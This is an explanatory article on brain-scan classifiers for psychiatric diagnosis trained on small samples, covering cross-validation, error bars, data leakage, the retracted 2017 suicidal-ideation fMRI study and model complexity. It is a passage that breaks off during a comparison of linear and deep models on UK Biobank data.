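# Interpretability and accuracy in clinical classifiers trained on small neuroimaging samples

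## What are these classifiers, and why do they have so few patients to learn from?

A neuroimaging classifier is a computer program that uses a brain scan to assign a person to a group. The groups are usually "has the illness" and "does not have it", though some classifiers sort patients by whether a treatment is likely to help them. To build a classifier, researchers collect scans from people whose group they already know, and a learning algorithm adjusts a model until its answers match the known ones. These known answers are called labels, and the field has too few labelled people. Sowerby, Landsteiner and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroimaging and neurophysiologic biomarkers for diagnosis and prognosis of depressive disorders*, mapped the research on brain-based tests for six kinds of psychiatric disorder and found 441 studies, of which 263 had fewer than 100 participants.

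In a hypothetical study of this kind, a team that wants to tell people with depression from healthy people recruits 40 patients and 40 healthy volunteers, the controls. That size is realistic. *Whole-brain functional activity and connectivity for the classification of subjective tinnitus* (Song, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used scans from 63 patients who hear a sound with no outside source.

### From the scanner to a row of numbers

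Each of the 80 people lies in a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner, which can take structural or functional scans. Structural MRI records anatomy, such as how thick the cortex is and how much grey matter each part of the brain contains. Functional MRI (fMRI) records changes over time. Active brain tissue draws in fresh blood, and blood that carries oxygen has slightly different magnetic properties from blood that has given it up, so the signal shifts slightly where the brain has been active. fMRI is therefore a slow and indirect measure of what neurons do.

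Both kinds of scan divide the head into voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels. *Data-driven techniques for translational neuroscience and personalized neuro-health* (Subedi, Rajakaruna and colleagues, 2026) uses example fMRI data with a grid of 64 by 64 by 33, or 135,168 voxels, some of them in the empty space around the head. In fMRI, each voxel also has a time series, with a new reading every couple of seconds or so throughout the scan.

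Raw scans need a lot of cleaning before researchers can compare them. Software corrects for the scanner capturing the head one slice at a time, lines up the images if the person moved, and warps each brain to fit a standard template, so that a given voxel is in about the same place in everyone. It usually also blurs the images slightly and filters out slow drifts.

Then the team has to turn each scan into features, which are the numbers the classifier receives. Each person becomes a row of features. The team could use every voxel, but more often it divides the brain into regions with a published map and takes one number per region, such as its volume of grey matter. With fMRI, teams usually use functional connectivity, a measure of how closely the activity of two regions rises and falls together. Software averages the time series within each region and computes the correlation for every pair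 of regions. *Feeding the machine* (Cwiek, Rajtmajer and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 250 studies that trained classifiers on fMRI, and the median brain map had 90 regions. That gives 90 × 89 / 2 = 4,005 connections per person. *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies* (Ooi, Orban and colleagues, 2025) used 419 regions, which gives 87,571 connections. With that map, the imagined study would produce a table with 80 rows and more than 80,000 columns.

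According to *Advances in artificial intelligence for brain imaging and computer-aided diagnosis*, a 2026 review, fMRI results are sensitive to head movement, the researchers' choice of brain region map and how they define connectivity.

Electroencephalography (EEG) needs no scanner. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the small voltages that large groups of neurons produce together. EEG measures the timing of brain activity very precisely, but it is hard to tell where in the brain a signal came from. A common feature is the strength of the signal in one frequency band at one electrode, so 19 electrodes and five bands give a row of 95 numbers. A fifth of the studies that Sowerby and colleagues mapped used EEG, and three-quarters used some form of MRI.

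### The models

With the table ready, the team chooses a kind of model. Logistic regression gives every feature a weight, multiplies each person's features by those weights and adds everything up:

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

Here the x's are one person's features, the w's are the weights, b is a constant and p is the number of features. The formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) then turns the total into a probability of illness between 0 and 1. A linear support vector machine computes the same kind of total and assigns the person to a group based on whether it is above or below zero. Unlike logistic regression, it is trained to find the boundary that leaves the widest gap between patients and controls, so the people nearest the boundary determine its position. Support vector machines, linear or otherwise, appeared in 68% of the studies that Cwiek and colleagues reviewed.

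A random forest consists of perhaps several hundred decision trees and has no weights of this kind. Each tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions ("is this region smaller than so many cubic centimetres?"). Each tree is trained on a random sample of the people and the features, and the forest combines the trees' votes into one prediction.

A convolutional network usually works on the image itself. It slides small numerical filters across the scan and passes the results through many more layers of filters. Training sets the values in all the filters together, and there can be millions of these values. Deep networks of any kind appeared in only 8% of the studies in Cwiek and colleagues' review, but their literature search ended in 2021.

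Foundation models are a newer way to deal with the shortage of labels. They are first trained on unlabelled scans, which hospitals produce every day, using a task that needs no diagnosis, such as filling in parts of a scan that the software has blanked out. After this pretraining, researchers adapt the model with whatever labelled scans they have. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (Munk, Cerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition in which one track gave entrants 60,529 scans for pretraining. The entrants got 21 labelled cases to adapt the model to detect infarcts, which are areas of tissue that have died for lack of blood. *BrainDINO* (2026) describes a model pretrained on about 6.6 million image slices. Adapting it to a new diagnosis can mean updating as little as 0.6% of its parameters.

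### Training, testing and scores

When features outnumber people a thousand to one, a flexible enough model can classify all 80 people correctly because it was trained on their labels. Its accuracy on those people doesn't show how well it would classify a new patient. So the team trains the model on some people (the training set) and tests it on others (the test set). With only 80 people, a large test set leaves too few to train on, and a small one gives an erratic score.

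The usual solution is cross-validation. The team splits the 80 people into five groups of 16, each with eight patients and eight controls. It trains a model on four groups, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every group has been the test set once. Each person is therefore classified by a model that was not trained on their data, and the team averages the five scores. The team must repeat any step that uses the labels, including choosing which features to keep, within each training set. Otherwise information about the people in the test set reaches the model and inflates its score, which researchers call leakage.

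Suppose the five rounds end with 30 of the 40 patients and 34 of the 40 controls in the right group. Sensitivity, the share of patients the classifier identifies, is 75%. Specificity, the share of controls it identifies as healthy, is 85%. Accuracy, the share of everybody it gets right, is 64 out of 80, or 80%. Accuracy is the easiest of these to misread because it depends on the proportion of patients in the study. In a study with 10 patients and 90 controls, a program that labels everybody healthy is 90% accurate.

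Sensitivity and specificity also depend on a cut-off. The classifier gives each person a score, and the team decides how high the score must be to count as illness. A lower cut-off catches more patients but also wrongly flags more healthy people. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, summarises performance across all possible cut-offs. If each of the 40 patients is paired with each of the 40 controls, making 1,600 pairs, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the patient has the higher score. Guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1.

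### Why there are so few patients

Scanning more people would help, but it is expensive. The University of Pennsylvania's *Services and Rates* lists research MRI at $750 an hour for government-sponsored studies in the 2026 fiscal year. *CCIR FY26* (2025), the price list from the Mallinckrodt Institute of Radiology at Washington University in St Louis, gives a rate of $838 for federally funded work. In Boston, the Martinos Center's *Core Services Fee Schedule* lists $695 for internal users and $1,001 for academics from other institutions.

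Scanning can cost less than the rest of a study. Ooi and colleagues assume that an hour of scanning costs $500 to $1,000, and that recruitment, psychological testing and similar expenses add another $500 to $1,000 per person. Scanning each of the 80 people for an hour would then cost $80,000 to $160,000, including those expenses. Ooi and colleagues also calculated how best to divide a fixed budget between more people and longer scans. With $1 million and the lower price for both items, the best scan lasts 34.5 minutes, and the budget covers about 1,270 people. If the study also needs positron emission tomography, which uses a radioactive tracer, the expenses besides the fMRI scan might rise to $5,000 per person. The best fMRI scan then lasts 159 minutes, and $1 million covers about 158 people.

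Patients are also harder to find than volunteers. A single hospital may treat only a handful of people a year with a rare condition, and some labels take years to obtain. To predict which high-risk people will develop psychosis, researchers have to scan them and then wait to see who does. *Structural and Functional Neuroimaging Biomarkers as Predictors of Psychosis Conversion*, a 2026 review, covers classifiers trained on between 19 and 274 high-risk people, often with more than 100 features per person and sometimes more than 1,000.

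Some of the people who do turn up never produce a usable scan. *Neural correlates of risky monetary decision-making impacting others* (2026) reports losing 6 of 44 volunteers at the scanner. Three had nausea or claustrophobia, two could not see the screen with MRI-safe lenses, and one would have exceeded the limit on absorbed radio energy. These volunteers came from a university and the surrounding community, and a group of severely depressed patients is unlikely to do better.

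Labelling the data also takes experts. Of the 201 studies of depression diagnosis in Sowerby and colleagues' map, 111 used the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM, a scripted interview that follows the standard psychiatric manual, and 112 used a clinician's rating scale. Someone trained has to assess every participant. In the competition that Munk and colleagues describe, two of the organisers labelled the infarct cases and traced the outlines of tumours for another task. Relying on experts also limits the classifier to some extent, because it has no standard to match except the clinicians' judgement.

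Pooling scans between hospitals would help, but a head scan includes the person's face, and medical records come with legal duties. Every scan in the competition's pretraining collection was released with the face or skull removed. The labelled infarct and tumour scans came from hospitals in India and were permitted for use only in the competition.

As a result, published studies are about as small as the imagined one. The median size of the training sets that Cwiek and colleagues counted was 77 people. Patient groups alone are smaller. *Do You Match What I Match?*, a 2026 review of studies that use one popular fMRI task, found a median of 24.5 patients per group.

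### What "interpretable" can mean

If the imagined classifier reaches its 80%, people will want to know what it relies on. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) suggests that people want this when a test score doesn't capture everything they care about. In its medical example, a model that predicted death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk, because doctors had treated them more aggressively and fewer had died. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have taken away the treatment that lowered their risk. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed this problem.

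Lipton's main point is that "interpretable" covers several different properties. The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and the model's parameters in a reasonable time. A depression model that uses the volumes of three named brain regions is simulatable, since it has three weights and a constant and anyone can run it on a calculator. Decomposability means that each part of the model makes sense by itself, including each feature and weight. A model that puts a weight on a mixture of 500 voxels with no clear meaning isn't decomposable, because the features must be meaningful too. Algorithmic transparency, which deep networks lack, is a property of the training procedure and holds when someone can prove that training will settle on one solution.

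A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after a model is trained. It might be a map of the parts of the scan that most affected the answer, or a list of earlier patients with similar scans. Researchers can produce one even for a black box, a model whose parameters don't let anyone work out how it gets from scan to answer. The model remains a black box, and Lipton warns that such explanations can be plausible but misleading.

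People often call linear models interpretable without saying which of these they mean. A logistic regression trained directly on 100,000 voxels uses the formula above, so raising one voxel by one unit always changes the total by that voxel's weight. But a person doing one multiplication and one addition every second would need almost 28 hours to reproduce a single diagnosis.

The individual weights are hardly easier to interpret. One might be −0.0003 for a single voxel, a cube of tissue three millimetres across. That weight describes how the total would change if the signal in that voxel rose while the other 99,999 stayed the same, but neighbouring voxels tend to rise and fall together. A weight also depends on what else is in the model. In Lipton's example, vaccination can have a positive or a negative weight in a model of flu risk, depending on whether the features include old age, infancy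 or a weak immune system.

Data from 80 people also cannot determine 100,000 weights uniquely, because endlessly many sets of weights give the same 80 totals, one per person. The weights can shift in at least 99,920 independent directions without changing anyone's total. Standard training adds a penalty, often on the sum of the squared weights, which singles out one solution, so the model keeps its algorithmic transparency. But that solution depends heavily on the penalty, and a different penalty could yield a quite different map of the brain from the same 80 people. Lipton concludes that a large enough linear model can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

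Many researchers still believe that more accurate classifiers are harder to explain. Farahani, Fiok and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI*, summarise this trade-off as a scale with decision trees at one end, easy to explain but least accurate, and deep networks at the other. On this view, a team with 80 scans has to choose between a classifier it can understand and one that classifies more patients correctly.

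## How far can an accuracy figure from a few dozen people be trusted?

A team deciding whether to give up interpretability for accuracy first has to find out which classifier is more accurate. With a few dozen people, the error in either classifier's measured accuracy can easily be larger than the difference between the two. Some of that error is chance, because the people in the test set may happen to be easy or hard to classify. The rest comes from mistakes in the analysis, which nearly always raise the measured accuracy.

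### Accuracy as a coin toss

Suppose a classifier gets 75% of people right in the long run. Testing it on 34 people is like tossing a coin 34 times when the coin lands heads 75% of the time, and the measured accuracy is the share of heads. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured share and the true one, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of people tested. With p = 0.75, p(1 − p) is 0.1875. Dividing by 34 gives 0.0055, and the square root of that is 0.074, or 7.4 percentage points. About 95% of measured scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy.

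| People tested | Standard error | Where 95% of scores fall |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 7.4 points | 60% to 90% |
| 100 | 4.3 points | 67% to 83% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 72% to 78% |

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. A margin of five points either way takes about 290 people. The imagined study from the previous section, which classified 64 of 80 people correctly, has a 95% confidence interval for accuracy of roughly 71% to 89%.

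*Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) uses the same coin-toss model but gives the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which holds 90% of the scores. For 100 people, that range is about 7 points either way, compared with 8.5 points for the 95% interval. Papers report both, and the two are easy to confuse.

Small gaps between models are even harder to interpret. If a logistic regression classifies 30 of 40 people correctly and a deep network classifies 32 correctly, the gap between 75% and 80% accuracy is only two people. Because both models classified the same 40 people, only the people on whom they disagree help to tell them apart. If they disagree on six people and the network is correct on four of them, two equally good models would produce a result at least that favorable to the network about a third of the time. Even if they disagreed on only two people and the network was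 correct on both, there would be a one in four chance of that result with equally good models.

### How large the errors are on real scans

Varoquaux gathered the sample sizes of 642 neuroimaging studies and found a median of 89. For studies of that size, the coin-toss model is a best case because it assumes that every test is independent and that the classifier stays the same throughout. In practice, cross-validation trains a new classifier in every round, and scans are often correlated with one another.

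Varoquaux, Raamana and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing and tuning brain decoders*, measured the error in cross-validated accuracy on real brain data. They set aside half of each data set, cross-validated classifiers on the other half, and compared the cross-validated score with the score on the held-out half. The cross-validated score was typically off by around 10 percentage points in either direction.

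Varoquaux used simulated data, for which the true accuracy is known, to measure the error in cross-validated accuracy. Varoquaux generated two artificial groups that a linear support vector machine could tell apart about 75% of the time, cross-validated the classifier on a small sample, tested it on 10,000 new cases, and repeated this 1,000 times. With leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests on each person in turn, the 5th-to-95th-percentile errors were about 19 points for 30 people, 10 for 100, 6 for 300 and 3 for 1,000. The errors were much the same with an ideal classifier that needed no training. So most of the error comes from having few people to test on, and a better learning algorithm would not remove it.

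The same thing happened in a 2014 Kaggle contest, where entrants trained models to recognise schizophrenia from scans of 86 people. The organisers scored every entry twice, once on 30 people and once on another 28. Varoquaux found that the two scores differed by up to about 15 points in either direction for most entries. Both scores contain error, so either one alone is probably off by less than that, but a 15-point difference is enough to make a mediocre entry look impressive.

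Many papers report an error bar, but it is often too small. It is usually a standard error calculated from how much the scores vary between rounds of cross-validation. This calculation treats the rounds as independent, but they share most of their training people, and with repeated random splits they share test people too. In Varoquaux's simulations with 100 people and 50 random splits, this method gave an error of 2 points when the real one was 8. Running 500 splits would shrink the reported error further, even though the sample would be no larger.

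### Picking the best of many results

Researchers also rarely run just one analysis. They must choose how much to blur the images, how many features to keep and which model to train, and there is seldom one right answer. To test how much these choices matter, Varoquaux used scans of one volunteer who had looked at pictures of faces and places over 12 sessions. Varoquaux swapped the two labels in every other session, which left nothing consistent to learn, so an unbiased accuracy estimate should be close to 50%. Varoquaux then used almost 50 standard pipelines to try to tell the labels apart.

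With all 12 sessions, the pipelines, all of them reasonable choices, scored between 44% and 52%. The best reached 57% with six sessions and 71% with four. A researcher who had only those four sessions, tried every pipeline and reported the best result would have had a respectable accuracy figure from meaningless labels. All the scans came from one person, and scans taken close together resemble one another, so part of the 71% may reflect oddities of those four sessions.

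Journals then select for high accuracy again, this time across studies. If 100 teams each tested a classifier no better than chance on 34 people, about three would classify 23 or more correctly (68% or better). Those three would be the most likely to publish. Varoquaux plotted reported accuracy against sample size for the studies in several reviews and found that small studies generally reported higher accuracy than large ones.

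Small samples can produce higher accuracy figures than a large one even when they are drawn from the same mix of patients. The best evidence comes from depression. Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, had structural scans from 1,868 people, half of them patients. A classifier trained and tested on the full data set was 61% accurate. They then imitated small studies by drawing samples of 4 to 150 people from the same pool, and accuracy went as high as 95% with 20 people and 75% with 100. Large studies also combine hospitals, scanners and kinds of patients, which may make classification harder, but Varoquaux points to a study of autism in which pooling scans from many sites improved the predictions.

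These figures come from the top of the range of scores that chance can produce. If a classifier's true accuracy is 61%, the coin-toss model puts 95% of its scores on samples of 20 people between about 40% and 82%, and a score of 95% should come up less than once in a thousand tries. Low scores are about as common as high ones, but few teams would write a paper about a classifier that scored 45%.

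Flint and colleagues recommend larger test sets. In their experiments, a large enough test set protected against misestimating accuracy, but a larger data set alone did not. This follows from the formula, where n is the number of people tested. A team that recruits 100 more people and puts nearly all of them in the training set may get a better classifier, but will know little more about how accurate it is. Flint and colleagues describe the remedy as fairly cheap and available in most cases. It is less available to a team with 80 people and a rare illness, which would have to borrow test cases from shared collections, introducing differences between hospitals.

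Large tests of classifiers for psychiatric illness have had disappointing results. *From multivariate methods to an AI ecosystem* reports that the winning entry in an international contest to recognise depression from the structural scans of 2,240 people was 65% accurate, while numerous smaller studies had reported more than 80% or 90%.

### How leakage gets in

An error bar reflects only chance variation. It does not account for bias from test-set leakage, which can occur even in a study that appears to follow all the rules.

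In the imagined study with 4,005 connections for each of 80 people, the team compares patients with controls on every connection and keeps the ten that differ most. It then splits the people into five groups and cross-validates a model that uses only those ten connections. This procedure is flawed because the team chose the connections using everybody's labels, including those of the people it later tested, even though each person is classified by a model that did not train on them.

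Choosing features using everyone's data, including the test people's, can greatly inflate accuracy. Suppose all 4,005 connections are independent random noise. The ten that differ most between patients and controls will still differ by about 0.74 standard deviations on average, because there were so many to choose from. The gap is present in the test people too, since their data helped to select those connections. Together, the ten gaps are enough to classify between 85% and 90% of the 80 people correctly, although accuracy on new people would be 50%. If the team instead chooses the features within each training set of 64, those features will show no systematic gap in the other 16 people, and the score will drop to about 50%.

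Tuning causes the same problem. Most models have settings that training does not determine, such as the strength of the penalty on the weights. If the team cross-validates 50 settings and reports the best score, it has used the test people to pick the setting.

Leakage also occurs when the same person is in both the training and test sets. If a study has two scans of each patient, taken a year apart, a random split can put one in each set. The model can then classify the test scan correctly by recognising the person's anatomy, without detecting any sign of the illness. This has been a particular problem in studies that train deep networks to detect Alzheimer's disease. To prevent this leakage, the team has to keep all of each person's scans in the same set.

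### Nested cross-validation and permutation tests

Nested cross-validation lets a team tune a model without using the people it will be tested on, by running one cross-validation inside another. In each outer round of the imagined study, the team sets aside 16 people, splits the other 64 into five groups for the inner cross-validation, tries all 50 settings on them and picks the best. It then retrains the model on all 64 with that setting and tests it once on the 16. Over the five outer rounds, this means training 1,250 models in the inner loops and five more for the tests, which takes little time with a linear model and a lot with a deep network.

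The five rounds may well pick different settings, so the final score describes the whole procedure rather than one model. Varoquaux and colleagues found that nested cross-validation avoids the bias, but that a sensible default setting without tuning can sometimes do better. They advise against leave-one-out, because its estimates are unstable and biased, and prefer repeated random splits.

A permutation test checks whether a score could have come from chance. Researchers randomly shuffle the "patient" and "control" labels and rerun the whole analysis, perhaps 1,000 times, counting how often the shuffled labels give a score at least as high as the real ones. If that happens nine times, the p-value is (9 + 1) / (1,000 + 1), or about 1%.

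The shuffling has to come before every step that uses the labels. In the noise example, if a team chose its ten connections first and shuffled afterwards, the shuffled scores would be around 50%, and its 88% would look like a real effect. If it chose the connections again after each shuffle, the shuffled data would also score about 88%, and the leak would be obvious. A permutation test does not narrow the error bar, so a score can be clearly better than chance while the true accuracy remains very uncertain. Google Scholar searches by Varoquaux suggested that only about 15% of papers that decode fMRI data used permutation tests.

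### How much leakage inflates scores

In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) deliberately introduced five forms of leakage in four data sets to measure their effect on models that predict personal characteristics from brain connectivity. Selecting features on the training and test data together drastically inflated the scores, as did including the same people in both sets. The other forms made little difference. Leakage had a larger effect in small data sets.

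Data leakage is also common. *The effects of data leakage on connectome-based machine learning models*, the preprint of the same work, cites a review that found leakage in 329 papers across 17 fields.

Pooling many studies does not cancel out the effect of leakage, because leakage biases them all in the same direction. A 2024 meta-analysis compared brain scans with clinical information for predicting whether depression treatment would work. It reported a log diagnostic odds ratio, a measure that combines sensitivity and specificity, of 2.53 for MRI and 1.62 for clinical variables. If sensitivity and specificity were equal, these would correspond to about 78% and 69%. Van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025), in *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*, objected that leakage in the underlying studies had affected the pooled estimates. If they are right, the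 apparent advantage of an expensive scan over clinical information may be partly an artefact.

### The suicidal-ideation study

In 2017 a team led by Marcel Just, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that it could identify young adults with suicidal thoughts from fMRI scans. The main analysis covered 17 people with suicidal thoughts and 17 healthy controls. In the scanner, participants read 30 words (ten related to suicide, ten positive and ten negative) and thought about what each one meant.

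The classifier was a Gaussian naive Bayes model, one of the simplest kinds. It stores the average value of each feature in each group and how widely the values spread around that average. For each group, it then calculates how likely each of a new person's values would be and multiplies those likelihoods together. It is called "naive" because it assumes the features are unrelated within each group. The features here were the responses of five places in the brain to six words ("death", "cruelty", "trouble", "carefree", "good" and "praise"), which gave 30 numbers per person.

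Using leave-one-out cross-validation, the team reported classifying 31 of the 34 people correctly, or 91%. The team also offered an explanation of why the classifier worked. Several of the five places were in regions that earlier research had linked to thinking about oneself. When the team compared the responses with brain patterns for particular emotions, "death" evoked more shame and "trouble" more sadness in the suicidal group. A clinician could follow this explanation, and it fitted what psychologists already believed about suicidal thinking. According to Scimex's *Using machine learning to identify suicidal patients*, an accompanying editorial suggested that such techniques could become a tool for psychiatric diagnosis if larger studies replicated the results.

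The error bar on 31 correct runs out of 34 goes from about 76% to 98%, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation for the result. The problem was how the team chose the six words and five brain regions. It used a stepwise search, which finds the word that best separates the groups, then adds the next best, and stops when accuracy no longer improves. It searched for the regions in a similar way. There are about 31 billion ways to choose six words out of 30 and five regions out of roughly 25. The search tried only a small fraction of them, but it still had a lot of freedom for a study of 34 people.

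In *Towards increasing the clinical applicability of machine learning biomarkers in psychiatry*, Dukart, Weis and colleagues (2021) reran the original team's code with different settings. They identified six choices in the analysis, such as leaving out the visual areas at the back of the brain and keeping the 1,200 most stable voxels. All six were set to the value that gave the highest accuracy, which would seldom happen if the choices were arbitrary. Even minor changes often lowered the accuracy substantially. They also shuffled the labels 800 times and found a 95% interval of about 20 points for the accuracy.

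They also objected to the choice of participants. The team had left more than half of the people it enrolled out of the main analysis because their scans did not show the expected responses clearly enough. It later tested the classifier on the 21 suicidal participants it had excluded and reported 87% accuracy, but it compared them with the same 17 controls as before and did not test the 24 excluded controls. Nobody could tell, therefore, whether the classifier would have wrongly flagged healthy people with poor scans.

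Verstynen and Kording (2023), in *Overfitting to ‘predict’ suicidal ideation*, challenged the search used to select words and brain regions. They did not have the exact code for the search, but they could undo its results by putting back the words and regions it had discarded.

| Words | Regions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The six selected | The five selected | 91% |
| The six selected | All | 65% |
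| All 30 | The five selected | 59% |
| All 30 | All | 41% |

Only the version in the last row kept the test people's data out of feature selection. It classified 14 of 34 people correctly, while guessing would get 17 right on average, with a standard error of about three. Verstynen and Kording also ran their own standard stepwise search. It selected one word, "vitality", which was not among the original six, and two regions, only one of which overlapped with the original five. The classifier was 32% accurate with these features.

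The 41% figure removes the evidence that the scans held information about suicidal thoughts. It does not prove that they held none, because using all the words and regions gives the model hundreds of mostly noisy numbers per person, which could hide a weak signal. The original team came to accept that the evidence was gone and withdrew the paper in April 2023. The *Retraction Note* (Just, Pan and colleagues, 2023), reproduced by Retraction Watch, says that the method overestimated accuracy because the features "were tuned to that particular dataset".

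The retraction took almost six years. Other researchers questioned the sample size on Twitter soon after publication, and Verstynen and Kording submitted their critique in the summer of 2020. Simon Eickhoff, one of Dukart's co-authors, told Retraction Watch that he would have preferred to leave the article online next to its critiques.

The model's simplicity did not help anyone spot the error. Thirty named features with an average for each group are easy to inspect, but the mistake was in the steps before training, which the model's parameters do not record. If anything, the psychological account made matters worse, because it gave readers a reason to believe the 91%. Such an account was also easy to produce, since most regions of the frontal cortex have been linked to something relevant to mood or the self. "Vitality" would have been as plausible as "carefree".

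### The larger study

Just's team had promised a bigger study since 2018, and it appeared in March 2026 as *Neural Representations of Death-Related Concepts Identify Conceptual Alteration of Self* (Just, Mason and colleagues, 2026). It included 89 people with suicidal thoughts and 65 controls, according to *How “mindreading” AI detects hidden suicidal thoughts* (Dolan, 2026), an article on the news site PsyPost. The team excluded another 77 people whose minds had wandered during the 25-minute task. This time the classifier used regions that previous studies had linked to thinking about oneself. Choosing regions from earlier research is a good way to avoid leakage if that research used different people.

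Accuracy was between 57% and 61%. Because 89 of the 154 people were suicidal, labeling everyone "suicidal" would be right 58% of the time, so the result is only meaningful if the score gives the two groups equal weight. In that case chance is 50%, the standard error is about four points, and the evidence for a weak signal ranges from borderline to fairly convincing. According to Dolan, Just said that the method is not currently practical for routine screening.

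The words that separated the groups changed along with the accuracy. In the 2017 study, only one of the six, "death", came from the list related to suicide, and the other five were positive or negative words. Dolan reports that in the 2026 study only the suicide-related words separated the groups, and the positive and negative words did no better than chance.

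## Do complex models predict better than simple ones when data are scarce?

Tejavibulya, Rolison and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the future of neuroimaging predictive models in mental health*, accept that making a model easier to interpret usually reduces its accuracy somewhat, but they advise psychiatric researchers to lean towards the interpretable model. Even the best classifiers based on brain scans are only modestly accurate. A black box with that accuracy would be no use in a clinic and would teach researchers little about the illness, while an equally accurate interpretable model might at least teach them something.

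Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, had already called the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth in the 2019 paper *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, which mainly criticizes explaining black boxes after training. Rudin argued that deep networks and logistic regression are often about equally accurate when the data are a table of meaningful measurements. One reason, according to Rudin, is that many different models usually fit a limited data set about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple enough to interpret.

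Rudin's claim that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones applies to data made of meaningful measurements, but a brain scan is an image until software turns it into a table. Deep networks predict far better than simple models on photographs, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. So the claim holds for brain scans only if a few hundred regional measurements keep most of what the image reveals about the illness, or if there are too few patients for a network to learn the rest.

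### What "simple" has to mean

Statisticians divide a model's errors into bias and variance. Suppose 100 teams each recruit a different 80 people and train the same kind of model. Bias is the error that remains when the 100 models' predictions are averaged, because that kind of model can't represent the real relationship. Variance is how much the 100 models disagree because each team had different people. When the model predicts a number, such as a symptom score, the expected squared error is exactly

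error = bias² + variance + noise

where noise is the part that no model could predict. The terms don't add up so neatly for yes-or-no answers, but the same tension exists. Flexible models have low bias and high variance, and restrained models have the opposite. Recruiting more people lowers the variance and leaves the bias of a fixed model more or less alone, which is why small samples favour restraint and large ones favour flexibility.

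A linear model can overfit when features outnumber people. In the imagined study with 80 people and 4,005 connections, a linear model has 4,005 weights. Suppose the team wants the model to output exactly +1 for every patient and −1 for every control. That gives 80 equations with 4,005 unknowns. They have a solution unless one person's row of features is an exact weighted mixture of other people's rows, which practically never happens with noisy measurements. The equations still have a solution if the team shuffles the labels, so the model will match all 80 labels even though they are meaningless.

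A formula that Jimenez‐Mesa, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning in small sample neuroimaging studies*, used shows how quickly this freedom grows. They had structural scans of 58 people with schizophrenia and 56 healthy controls, and measured the length, average depth and maximum depth of 49 of the grooves (sulci) on the brain's surface. That makes 147 features, already more than the number of people. They compared a linear support vector machine with a small neural network. Besides cross-validating both, they trained the linear model on all 114 people and subtracted an upper limit on how far its accuracy on those people could exceed its true accuracy:

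gap ≤ √( ln(N / η) / 2n )

N = 2 × [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d − 1)]

Here n is the number of people, d is the number of features, η is the accepted risk that the limit fails (5%), and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. N is the number of different ways in which a linear model with d weights can split n people into two groups. With one weight there are two ways. Once d reaches n, there are 2ⁿ, which is every possible labelling. For 114 people, the formula gives these limits:

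| Features | Largest gap between training and true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13 points |
| 2 | 19 points |
| 5 | 29 points |
| 10 | 38 points |
| 114 or more | 60 points |

With 114 features, a linear model that classifies everyone in the training set correctly could do worse than a coin toss on new people. This is the worst case, and the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new people is usually smaller. The formula holds only if the features were chosen without using the labels. Jimenez‐Mesa and colleagues condensed their features with partial least squares, which uses the labels, so a limit based only on the number of condensed features would be too optimistic.

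The comparison between the linear model and the network is also weak evidence about which predicts better. With 114 people, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 4.3 points, or about five people.

Using few features is one way to restrain a model. The other is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the quantity that training minimises:

(error on the training people) + λ × (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₚ²)

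In ridge regression, a larger penalty λ keeps the weights closer to zero. This biases the estimates but can greatly reduce their error. Suppose a connection has a true weight of 0.05 in predicting a symptom score, with both measured in standard deviations, and is unrelated to the other features. An estimate from 80 people has a standard error of about 0.11, more than twice the weight, and an expected squared error of 0.0125. Multiplying every such estimate by one-sixth, the best multiplier in this case, reduces the expected squared error to 0.0021. With 8,000 people the best multiplier would be 0.95, so the penalty would hardly matter.

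Another common penalty, the lasso, uses the absolute sizes of the weights instead of their squares. It sets most weights to exactly zero, while ridge keeps every feature with a small weight. Both restrain the model, but only the lasso leaves few enough features for the model to be simulatable in Lipton's sense. Researchers can also restrain neural networks, for example by stopping training early or by starting from a network pretrained on other people's scans.

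### Brain scans and handwritten digits

If simple models predict better on small samples, there should be a sample size at which flexible models overtake them. Schulz, Yeo and colleagues (2020) looked for this point in *Different scaling of linear models and deep learning in UKBiobank brain images*. UK Biobank is a long-running study of British volunteers, about 9,300 of whom had both structural and functional scans at the time. The team compared three linear methods, three kernel methods and three deep networks, training each on between 100 and 8,000 examples. A kernel method classifies new cases by their similarity to the training cases, using a similarity measure the researcher chooses in advance, which lets it draw curved boundaries between groups. A deep network in effect learns its own measure during training.

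On a standard set of handwritten digits, logistic regression, a linear method, was 72% accurate when trained on 100 images, and a typical kernel method was 73% accurate. Kernel methods began to clearly outperform linear ones at about 1,000 images. At 8,000, every kernel method was at least four points more accurate than every linear one, and a convolutional network reached 98.6%, three points above the best kernel method. On photographs of clothing, which are harder to classify, kernel methods did not clearly outperform linear ones until about 4,000 images.

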